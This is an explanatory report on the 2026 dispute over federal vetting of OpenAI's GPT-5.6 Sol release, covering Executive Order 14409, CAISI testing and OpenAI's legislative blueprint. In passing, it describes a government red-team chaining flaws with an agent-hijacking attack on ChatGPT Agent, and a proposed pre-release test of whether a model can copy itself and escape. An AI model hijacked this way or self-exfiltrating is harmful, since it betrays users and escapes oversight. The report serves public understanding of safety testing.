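# OpenAI's objection to federal vetting of the GPT-5.6 Sol release

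## How GPT-5.6 Sol came to need government-approved customers

GPT-5.6 is a family of three AI models from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. The most powerful, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI made the family available only to about 20 customers whom the US government had approved. The public got access on 9 July. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that it was limiting access at the government's request and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

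In a pre-release evaluation, government staff test a model before it goes on sale, but the evaluation by itself gives them no power to stop the sale. A release approval is a government decision, formal or informal, that a model's release or a customer's access to it depends on. OpenAI had taken part in evaluations since 2024, but first faced a release approval in June 2026. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described the administration's request to OpenAI as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch before it happened.

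### Sol, Terra and Luna

The number in "GPT-5.6" marks the generation. Sol, Terra and Luna are tiers of ability, which OpenAI intends to update independently. OpenAI charges for all three by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word.

| Model | Role in the family | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | Flagship | $5 | $30 |
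| Terra | Everyday work | $2.50 | $15 |
| Luna | Speed and low cost | $1 | $6 |

Sol also came with a "max" setting, which gives it more time to reason, and an "ultra" mode, which lets it delegate parts of a complex job to other AI agents, called subagents.

Officials were concerned about cybersecurity. OpenAI called Sol its most capable model yet in that field. The company said Sol was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws, while using about a third as many output tokens. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April because of what hackers could do with it. OpenAI judged Sol's cyber ability to be below "Critical", the top level in its own Preparedness Framework for grading dangerous abilities.

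The limits nevertheless applied to the whole family, including Luna, the cheapest tier, and Terra. OpenAI says Terra performs about as well as GPT-5.5, which it was already selling at twice Terra's price.

### CAISI and the testing OpenAI already accepted

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal body that tests frontier models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and it was still called that when it made its first agreements with developers, one with OpenAI and one with Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced them on 29 August 2024. Each company agreed to give the institute access to its major new models before and after their public release, and the institute planned to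 suggest ways to make the models safer. The announcement does not mention a power to delay a launch.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one test done under the arrangement that year. CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites on a user's behalf, and later attacked the released version. Its team found two previously unknown security flaws. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections stood in the way, but they then combined them with an attack that hijacked the AI agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, it would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI had launched the product without waiting for the test's result, and it fixed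 the flaws within one business day.

This work expanded in the spring of 2026. On 5 May, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with safeguards weakened or removed so that testers can measure what the underlying model can do. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. NIST also said CAISI had renegotiated its older partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. MeriTalk, a government-technology outlet, identified those partnerships as the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

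OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.5, went through this channel. Rozen (2026) reported in *OpenAI provided GPT-5.5 to US for national security testing, executive said* that Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, had written on LinkedIn that the government received early access to the model. Its system card, the safety report OpenAI published with it, lists a CAISI evaluation of its biological capabilities.

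Developers sometimes released models to selected users first. In April OpenAI had offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with looser restrictions on security work, to defenders through its own Trusted Access programme. According to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), the company briefed federal officials on it and then began briefing members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, to get them vetted and signed up. The government's say in choosing the early users was new in June.

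### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after what Axios described as weeks of infighting over how restrictive and mandatory its testing programme should be. The Federal Register published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of the order concerns defending government and private computer systems. Section 3, "Secure Frontier Model Deployment", is the part that bears on GPT-5.6.

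Trump gave three departments 60 days to set up a review process: the Treasury; the Department of War, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA); and the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role. So do the National Cyber Director, who coordinates federal cybersecurity policy, and the president's assistant for science and technology.

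The departments' first task was to build a classified benchmarking process to measure AI models' cyber abilities, and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer cannot tell from public information whether its model will exceed the threshold. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

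They also had to design a voluntary framework together with developers. It would let a developer do the following:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model;
- let officials examine a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to select those trusted partners, the organisations that get the model before the public does.

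News reports, such as Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026), commonly described the 30 days as a period before public release. Under the order, the period comes earlier, before the partners receive the model. A developer that used the whole framework would have the model designated, give the government up to 30 days with it, release it to the agreed partners, and then launch it to everyone. The order sets no length for the partner stage, whose stated purpose is to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. An earlier section asks CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such models where appropriate.

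Section 3 ends by providing that nothing in it may be read as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new AI models. Under a standard closing clause, the order also creates no right that a company could enforce against the government in court.

OpenAI accepted the scheme at once. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Restricts Access to Latest AI Models at US Government Request*, reports on 5 June quoted George Osborne, the company's head of countries, as promising that it would comply with the order and let the government assess its models before release. But the 60 days ran until 1 August, and OpenAI had Sol ready in the last week of June, so the company and the officials it was dealing with had to improvise. OpenAI executives told reporters on 26 June that no voluntary framework existed yet, according to WIRED's *OpenAI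 Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

### From the first previews to the public launch

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the June launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attended preview meetings at the White House in early June. Talks over the release began before 12 June, when Anthropic withdrew its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in response to Commerce Department export controls. OpenAI thought it might have to stagger its launch, but it did not foresee that the government would want to approve each customer or would start with only about 20.

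That changed in the week of 22 June. Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*, citing the technology news site The Information, reports that OpenAI shared its plan for a staggered release with officials. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called Altman on 24 June and advised against even that tentative launch until other agencies had signed off.

Accounts of the call vary in how far Lutnick went. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* reports that he warned Altman against releasing the model to the public without prior approval from government agencies, which is narrower than a warning against any launch. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" the model. In every account, he wanted agencies' consent, whereas CAISI's agreements with developers,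 as publicly described, cover only access and feedback.

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch: the Office of the National Cyber Director, under Sean Cairncross, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios. They wanted a small group of government-approved partners to have the model first, while the administration built its framework for testing. Axios' source attributed the intervention to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Altman described the request to his staff that same Wednesday.

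None of these officials had a lead role under section 3 of the executive order. The order put the Departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security in charge of the new process and listed the posts held by Lutnick, Cairncross and Kratsios for consultation. A CNN report carried by Hiru News described confusion among companies about who was directing policy, since the request to OpenAI came from the White House and the order to Anthropic came from the Commerce Department.

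The Information broke the story on Thursday 25 June. At a question-and-answer session the day before, Altman had told employees that GPT-5.6 would go to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked for this, and that he considered it the best path to a wide release as soon as possible. In a memo on Thursday, he wrote that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" throughout the preview. He hoped to open the model to everyone a "couple of weeks later" if nothing went wrong. He also wrote that OpenAI had made clear to the government that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

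The limited preview opened on Friday 26 June. Axios reported that around 20 companies had access, and OpenAI did not name them, according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. They could use the models through OpenAI's programming interface, which lets companies build the models into their own software, and through Codex, its coding tool. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the models were also available through Amazon's Bedrock platform. ChatGPT users had no access.

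OpenAI presented the preview as short from the start. It told reporters that the government knew of and supported its plan for a broad launch, barring concerns that arose during the additional testing period. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that in the meantime human testers would spend two more weeks trying to break the model's protections. OpenAI also wanted to learn from the preview customers how often its safeguards interfered with legitimate work, since requests from attackers and defenders can look alike at first.

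Over the next week and a half, CAISI ran further tests. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, who stayed to answer officials' questions, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Meanwhile, Altman held talks with Lutnick and with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department did have a lead role under the order. Altman called these talks a "collaborative back and forth" that led OpenAI to make "many changes" before the wide release (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). He did not describe the changes, so the public cannot tell whether they were to the model, its safeguards or the rollout plan, or whether CAISI's tests prompted any of them.

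On Tuesday 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch. Late that night OpenAI announced on X that all three models would go public on Thursday. It added that it was "expanding preview access globally now", according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. But a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted", that companies decide the timing and scope of their releases, and that any testing or meetings with government experts are voluntary. Smillie reported, however, that OpenAI spoke of a green light from US government leadership.

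GPT-5.6 became available to the public on Thursday 9 July, thirteen days after the preview opened and more than three weeks before the deadline for the framework that was supposed to govern such releases. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* reported that a new agent for office tasks came out the same day, and that Altman called the government's technical capabilities "impressive".

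### How customers got their clearance

Nearly everything known about how the first customers gained access comes from OpenAI, which described the procedure in more than one way. Altman wrote in his memo that the government was approving access customer by customer. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives gave a looser description at the 26 June briefing, saying that the company sends the government a list and then gets feedback on it. OpenAI also told Roytburg and Nolan that it shared names and received the government's response, though they reported that customers "must first be cleared". OpenAI's public announcement was milder than any of these, referring to trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", a phrase that could also describe a company simply notifying officials of its choices.

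The accounts agree that OpenAI picked the candidates and submitted their names, officials responded, and the customers then received access. The accounts differ on whether officials decided on each name or commented on a list.

The executives told reporters that they could not share details of how the White House was approving customers, so it is unclear which officials read the list, what they checked for, how long they took to answer and whether they turned anyone down. OpenAI planned to submit a longer list, including some international partners, the following week.

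## OpenAI's case for federal testing without federal approval

### The objection of 26 June

In one paragraph of the post announcing the limited preview, OpenAI wrote that "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders and global partners who need them. The company accepted the process as a "short-term step" because it thought this was the surest way to make the models widely available within weeks. Meanwhile, it said it would work with the administration on the executive order's framework and on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

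Altman made much the same argument in his memo to staff. He called the arrangement "not our preferred long term model" and promised to work with the government and others in the industry on "a more sustainable approach for future releases", according to Axios.

Neither the post nor the published parts of the memo criticised government testing, and OpenAI objected to government approval of customers only as a permanent arrangement. The common summary that OpenAI said government vetting should not exist is therefore wrong about testing and overstated about customer approval. Some news reports at the time were more careful. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) described a warning that gated access "should not become the default", and Roytburg and Nolan kept the words "long-term".

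OpenAI also did not demand that officials stay out of early access altogether. The framework under Executive Order 14409, which the company said it was helping to develop, would let developers and officials choose trusted partners together. OpenAI did not explain why it could accept this arrangement but not the June process. The visible difference is that the order provides for a written, voluntary procedure with a 30-day cap on the government's advance access, while the June preview had no published rules or fixed end date.

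OpenAI also had its own reasons for releasing Sol in stages. One, it wrote, was that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. Some customers would therefore have waited even without the government's process, so that process explains only part of the harm OpenAI described.

### The blueprint of 3 June

OpenAI had already described the system it wanted in a nine-page proposal for federal legislation, released on 3 June, the day after Trump signed the order. In the accompanying post, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI praised the order as "another important step forward". The proposal, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), goes further than the order by calling for mandatory rather than voluntary testing.

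The blueprint's central provision would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable frontier models before their public release. CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk the finished system poses. The law would also specify when a later version needs a new evaluation, so that companies could keep releasing updates. The requirement would take effect only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. OpenAI didn't give a date for this or explain how to decide when CAISI was ready, so even if Congress had passed the blueprint the day it was published, the law would probably not have required a test of Sol.

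CAISI's role would be to "conduct evaluations and recommend mitigations—not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

The law would also give CAISI a deadline. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff, hardware or anything similar, the developer could release the model without penalty. Companies could show their models to outside researchers and testers before or during the government's review.

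Separately from the CAISI test, frontier developers would have to:

- assess their models for severe risks, including cyberattacks, biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and loss of human control, and explain how they manage whatever risk remains;
- publish their safety frameworks and reports on how they apply them, with redactions for security and trade secrets;
- hire an independent auditor every year, if they are large;
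- report critical safety incidents, such as dangerous behaviour by a released model or unauthorised access to its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- secure unreleased weights and protect whistleblowers.

OpenAI wanted "enforceable consequences" for companies that failed in these duties, and no blanket exemption from liability. CAISI-certified organisations would also periodically assess developers above certain capability thresholds, including the powerful models they use internally, which a test tied to public release can miss.

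OpenAI's proposal would also bar federal agencies from running a frontier system on their own devices unless it had undergone a recognised safety evaluation, and from buying products for sensitive work that rely on an unevaluated model. The wording requires only that a system has "undergone" an evaluation. OpenAI did not propose a pass mark, so the rule, read literally, would admit a model with a bad result. CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026) described a stronger requirement, a gate that vendors would have to clear to keep selling to the government.

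Finally, Congress would override state laws that regulate the same frontier risks. It would base a national law on the similar safety laws that California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have developed, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". States would keep their powers in areas such as child protection and electricity.

### The argument for leaving releases to developers

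OpenAI argued for federal testing on the grounds that governments need their own knowledge of what frontier models can do. It wrote that voluntary commitments and company policies are not enough, and that the federal government has assets no company can match, including classified intelligence, expertise in defending against weapons of mass destruction, and secure computing facilities. OpenAI was most concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. It said it saw early signs of this in current systems and that policymakers could see little of it.

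Few of the blueprint's critics dispute that the government should know more, but they disagree about who should produce that knowledge. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a provision-by-provision commentary, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on 18 June. Khan (2026) argued that the government's special assets are a reason for it to do the evaluating. Yet OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop its measures of self-improvement with developers, using data they supply. There is no agreed way to measure self-improvement or loss of control, so whoever writes the benchmark will largely decide what counts as dangerous. Khan accepted that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, and proposed that it publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over their content. Khan added that with only about five frontier developers to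 assess, government staff could do the work that OpenAI would give to a new industry of private assessors.

OpenAI then argues that the company that releases a model should answer for it. The developer would decide whether to release the model, disclose what CAISI found and face liability if severe harm followed. A developer also could not defend itself in court by pointing to a government approval, an advantage OpenAI did not mention.

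Khan found the liability section the least developed part of the document, although most of the other duties depend on it. OpenAI did not say what standard of care a developer must meet, who could sue, or whether following the framework would count as a defence. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, told CSO Online that the proposal was "an evidence-producing regime rather than an accountability-producing one". Shreeya Deshpande of the research firm Everest Group called it a credible path between voluntary commitments and licensing, but said its effect would depend on how strongly it was enforced.

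This step is also hard to reconcile with the opening pages, where OpenAI wrote that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI innovation. Under the blueprint, elected governments would write the rules and each company would still decide when to release its next model. CAISI could tell Congress that the pace had become dangerous, but slowing it would require a new law or an existing power outside the blueprint.

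OpenAI's last premise is that a power of approval would create bottlenecks and give officials too much discretion. The blueprint deals mainly with bottlenecks, so it includes a deadline and warns against "a single institutional gatekeeper". Officials then exercised this kind of discretion in the June preview, when they cleared customers without publishing any criteria. On 15 July, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) that it was understandable for the government to test models before its framework was ready, but that "an undefined federal process" could not produce a coherent safety regime. He asked for a process with set standards, timelines and procedures.

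Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who called OpenAI's proposal reasonable because a civilian agency would do the testing, mostly without classification. Ball thought the classified process in Trump's order was more likely to become a licensing system in practice.

The worry about bottlenecks is a good argument for a deadline and a larger CAISI staff, but a weaker one against giving CAISI any power to block releases. Congress could let CAISI block a release only if it found a serious danger before the deadline. Every other model could go ahead on time, so no queue for permission would form. OpenAI would then have to argue that officials cannot be trusted to define "serious danger" in advance and apply the definition evenly to every company.

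Khan pointed out that the deadline would leave developers freest to release untested models when CAISI was most overloaded. Khan read a House discussion draft as implying funding of roughly $100 million a year, and the hard part would be paying for scarce experts and classified computing. Khan suggested that a missed deadline could trigger a short extension instead of automatic release. OpenAI could accept an extension without giving CAISI a veto, though it would still delay a company waiting to launch.

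### Whether a test without a veto can protect anyone

Under the blueprint, a developer could release a model that CAISI had found too dangerous to release, provided the developer published the finding and its response. Khan judged that this makes the mandatory test close to advisory.

Advice can still prevent harm if the developer is willing to take it. OpenAI promptly fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, although CAISI had no power over the product. But those were ordinary software flaws, and fixing them quickly was in OpenAI's interest. A company would find it much harder to follow advice if that meant delaying a release for months while its competitors launched.

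The talks over GPT-5.6 are less useful as evidence. According to Quartz (2026), federal reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. Altman said that a company seeking broad access for a powerful model needs to be confident in its safety claims, "otherwise the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast". That need gives companies a real incentive to listen to testers. But officials were also controlling who could use the model, so nobody can tell how much OpenAI changed because of the tests and how much because it needed the limits lifted.

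Disclosure would add some pressure. Customers and journalists could read CAISI's warning, and people harmed by the model could cite it in court if the liability rules let them sue. Khan thought this combination could work for most risks but would be weakest for catastrophes, since a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack.

Mowshowitz argued that if a test came back "flashing red", the president and the security agencies would step in with or without specific authority, and the major labs would understand what was expected of them. His view gained some support later that month, when officials with no formal power to approve a launch asked OpenAI to restrict one and it agreed.

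If Mowshowitz is right, the test would protect the public better than the blueprint's text suggests, but through the kind of improvised intervention that OpenAI wants to avoid. OpenAI made another episode like June's more likely by leaving out any rule for a failed test, because officials who learn of a grave danger and have no lawful procedure for acting on it will probably improvise again.

OpenAI has not closed this gap. In July Lehane wrote that CAISI could shift frontier safety "toward preventing harm before it occurs" and away from relying mainly on accountability afterward. He did not repeat the sentence about not blocking releases, and he left CAISI's exact role for legislators to consider. But if a developer rejects CAISI's findings, the blueprint offers only publicity and accountability afterward. A mandatory test of this kind would therefore protect people from flaws that a developer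 is willing to fix, but would do little by itself about a dangerous model that a developer is determined to release.

### State laws and smaller companies

Some critics of the blueprint suspect that OpenAI mainly wants Congress to override state laws, and that accepting a federal test without a veto is a small concession in return. Mowshowitz treated the proposal as roughly that kind of bargain and thought it might be worth taking if the details were good. But he feared that Congress would weaken state laws that were already weak, that the administration would enforce the result selectively or not at all, and that Congress might never return to the subject. He reported that Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI safety legislation, liked much of the document but was very wary of giving up state powers.

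Khan set aside motive and looked at timing. Congress can override state laws with one vote, while CAISI would need years to develop its tests and certify assessors. California's SB 53 is already in force. If Congress cancelled it before the federal system worked, companies would temporarily be subject to neither. OpenAI wrote that the override should come with the federal framework "in place", which could mean that Congress has passed a law or that CAISI is actually testing models. OpenAI said the mandatory test should wait until CAISI was ready, but did not clearly set the same condition for the override.

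Lehane's July article comes closest to a reply. He wrote that until Congress acts, states should keep passing laws that mirror one another and so create a national standard in practice. A company that only wanted the states out of the way would be unlikely to encourage more of them to legislate. But he also wanted the states to keep to a few common elements: published safety frameworks and risk assessments, incident reports, and independent audits. He thought they should not manage major national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews.

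Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would have no power to block a release, and federal law would probably override any state law that gave a state regulator that power. OpenAI's position that releases should not require government approval would then apply nationwide. These documents do not establish OpenAI's motive.

Critics also say that such rules favour the largest companies. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had faced this criticism for supporting regulation. Gogia argued that big developers help to write the thresholds and audit templates that everyone else inherits, so that governance becomes "a moat dressed as maturity". Khan compared the audits and tests to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the frontier.

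OpenAI answered that the rules would apply only to the most capable models and should not lock "today's industry structure into law". Lehane added that conflicting state laws also cost small companies money they could spend on safety. As Khan observed, OpenAI's answer is incomplete because it does not specify where the threshold would be or who would pay for compliance. A high threshold would spare almost every start-up, but a low one would hurt small developers most if each company had to pay its own costs.

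Licensing would impose costs similar to those of testing and add the risk of refusal, so the objection is stronger against licensing than against the blueprint. The deadline might help a newcomer that CAISI had put at the back of the queue, but that company could still have trouble selling to the government. If CAISI ran out of time, the company could release its model to the public, while federal agencies would have to treat the model as unevaluated unless some other test counted as "recognized", a term OpenAI left undefined.

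### OpenAI's record on licensing

Three years before the blueprint, Altman had asked Congress to give the government the power that OpenAI now opposes. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in his opening statement on 16 May 2023 that the government might consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability. Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether such tools should need a licence. "We've been calling for this," Altman replied. When Graham proposed an agency that could also revoke the licence, Altman agreed that it should clearly have that power.

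Altman was most specific when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what rules they would write. He first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw licences and enforce safety standards. Second, he proposed safety tests that a model would have to pass before release, such as a check on whether it could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Third, he proposed independent audits.

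Altman limited his licensing proposal. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted the scheme for the approach to artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people across most kinds of work, and not for what models could do in 2023. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that new rules should not stop innovation by small companies, researchers and open-source projects. His written statement was also a little softer. Altman (2023), *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, recommended "licensing or registration requirements", and a registration rule need not give the government any power to refuse.

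Altman's answer on approval had changed by 8 May 2025, when he appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee. According to a machine transcript on Coconote, he was asked how harmful it would be if America followed the European Union and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". He said he thought that would be "disastrous". He then discussed what a country needs to build the best models, starting with computing power, algorithms and data.

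Accounts of this exchange have confused testing with approval, as have some later summaries of the GPT-5.6 dispute. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) says in its introduction to the hearing that Altman called it disastrous to require developers to vet their systems before release. The question was about requiring prior government approval, not about requiring companies to test.

Altman was lukewarm about standards at that hearing, but he did not reject all regulation. According to the U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 119-143*, Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether NIST needed to set standards. The other three said yes, but Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." He agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that regulation should depend on risk, and elsewhere he called for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

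| Date | Testing before release | Government power to refuse a release |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023, Altman | Yes, including tests a model must pass | Yes, through licences that an agency could withdraw |
| May 2025, Altman | No call for mandatory tests; NIST standards "can be helpful" | No; prior approval would be "disastrous" |
| June 2026, OpenAI's blueprint | Yes, mandatory once CAISI is ready | No |

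OpenAI's 2026 position on approval reverses what Altman said in 2023, though the change was already public by May 2025. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford called it a switch after the 2025 hearing, in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduced in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. OpenAI's objection on 26 June 2026 was consistent with the blueprint it had published three weeks before. OpenAI still wanted mandatory tests and independent audits, as Altman had in 2023, and it was asking for much more from the government on testing than he had in 2025.

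OpenAI could say in its defence that Altman told Hirono he wanted licensing only for future systems. That defence has become harder to make because OpenAI reported early signs of recursive self-improvement in the blueprint and listed loss of human control among the risks its framework should address. Altman had wanted licences for these kinds of danger, but OpenAI still proposed no power to stop a release. It did say that CAISI should be able to take on new responsibilities as risks become clearer, which leaves room for such a power later.

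Neither the blueprint nor Lehane's article explains why OpenAI stopped asking for a licensing agency. Altman's comments to Axios in September 2026 do not explain it either, though they may explain why no such agency exists. He said that after his 2023 testimony he had expected Congress to set up a "basic framework" for advanced AI. He thought it had not because the technology moves fast and people struggle to regulate the right things without slowing innovation.

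## The administration's case for a staggered release

OpenAI put its objection in writing, but the administration's reasons for limiting GPT-5.6 are known mostly from unnamed sources in news reports and from the opening of an executive order that Trump signed more than three weeks before the launch.

### Why officials wanted more time

Officials were mainly worried about hacking. A source told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and denied that the administration was taking a heavier hand in general. "This is what's happening with models of that caliber," the source said, adding that officials wanted to be sure the companies had adequate safeguards. A source told CNN, in the report carried by Hiru News, that both OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos.

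Anthropic said that its Mythos model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. Publicly releasing a similar model would give that ability to anyone with an account, including criminals and foreign spies. According to Reuters, officials wanted early access to spot threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before such tools spread widely.

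The best argument for waiting is that releasing a dangerous model could do more lasting harm than delaying a safe one. A delay would make customers wait a few weeks. OpenAI could switch off a dangerous model after release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but attackers would still know about the software flaws they had already found, and OpenAI could not undo their break-ins. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, reasoned in a similar way about Mythos in April. He told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model's public release "until our officials have figured everything out", as Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reported.

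This argument would justify a second delay as easily as the first, so it needs a limit. Officials supported a broad launch if the extra testing raised no concerns, but they did not publish what would count as a concern.

Lutnick's wish for every relevant agency to test the model also had a practical basis. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that CAISI's staff do not necessarily have the classified information or advanced cyber expertise available elsewhere in the government. A model could therefore pass CAISI's tests and still worry the NSA. The order was supposed to bring these agencies together in one process, but they had not finished designing that process when OpenAI was ready to launch. Officials could either let OpenAI launch before they had finished examining the model or ask it to wait.

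The administration had just treated a similar model differently. On 22 June, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work. The updated model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported little political pushback to the update, and the White House did not respond to questions about it.

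Capability alone therefore does not explain the June request. The number and kind of users may explain more. OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5-Cyber update as part of its work with security companies and researchers, while it wanted to sell GPT-5.6 to everyone. But this difference does not explain why Lutnick reportedly objected even to OpenAI's own plan for a staggered launch.

### How Mythos changed the administration's policy

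On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required companies building advanced models to report their safety test results to the government. Weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

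Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 changed that. On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of major banks to the Treasury to warn them about the model. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Regulators consider all the banks summoned important to the stability of the financial system. Hassett confirmed the meeting on television, and Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quoted him as saying that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks" with the bankers.

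These accounts describe the government warning banks, not banks asking for limits on AI. Still, the danger to banks helps explain why the Treasury became so involved in testing AI models. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, linked the Treasury's leading role in the order's cybersecurity work to the importance of protecting the financial sector and to Bessent's contacts with AI developers.

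Even David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's AI adviser until March and opposed most regulation, accepted part of the concern. He said on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks complained that this had alarmed everyone but said there was "some truth to it", according to the report on WCCB Charlotte's site.

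Anthropic had given Mythos to a small group of technology and finance companies so that they could repair important software before similar models became available. Kahn, citing press reports, wrote that the White House stopped Anthropic from adding more companies because of national security concerns. Officials later asked for a say in OpenAI's customer list too. Biden's rule had required companies to hand over test results but had not let officials choose customers, so in this respect Trump's administration went further than the policy it had revoked.

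### The drafting of Executive Order 14409

By early May, the White House was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models. Axios, citing The New York Times, reported that the options included a formal government review, while some officials wanted the government to see models first without the power to block them.

Hassett then publicly suggested that the government might license AI models, somewhat like the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, responded on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". An unnamed senior official told Politico that "one or two people" were intent on regulation and in the minority, according to Simple News Channel's repost, *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026).

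Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) reported on 8 May that the draft order no longer included compulsory approval. Officials and lobbyists continued to argue about how long the government should have access to a model and whether a voluntary review would stay voluntary.

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* published the draft that Trump was due to sign on 21 May. The draft would have let developers give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. It already contained the clause under which nothing in the section authorised mandatory licensing. OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated their support, according to Kahn.

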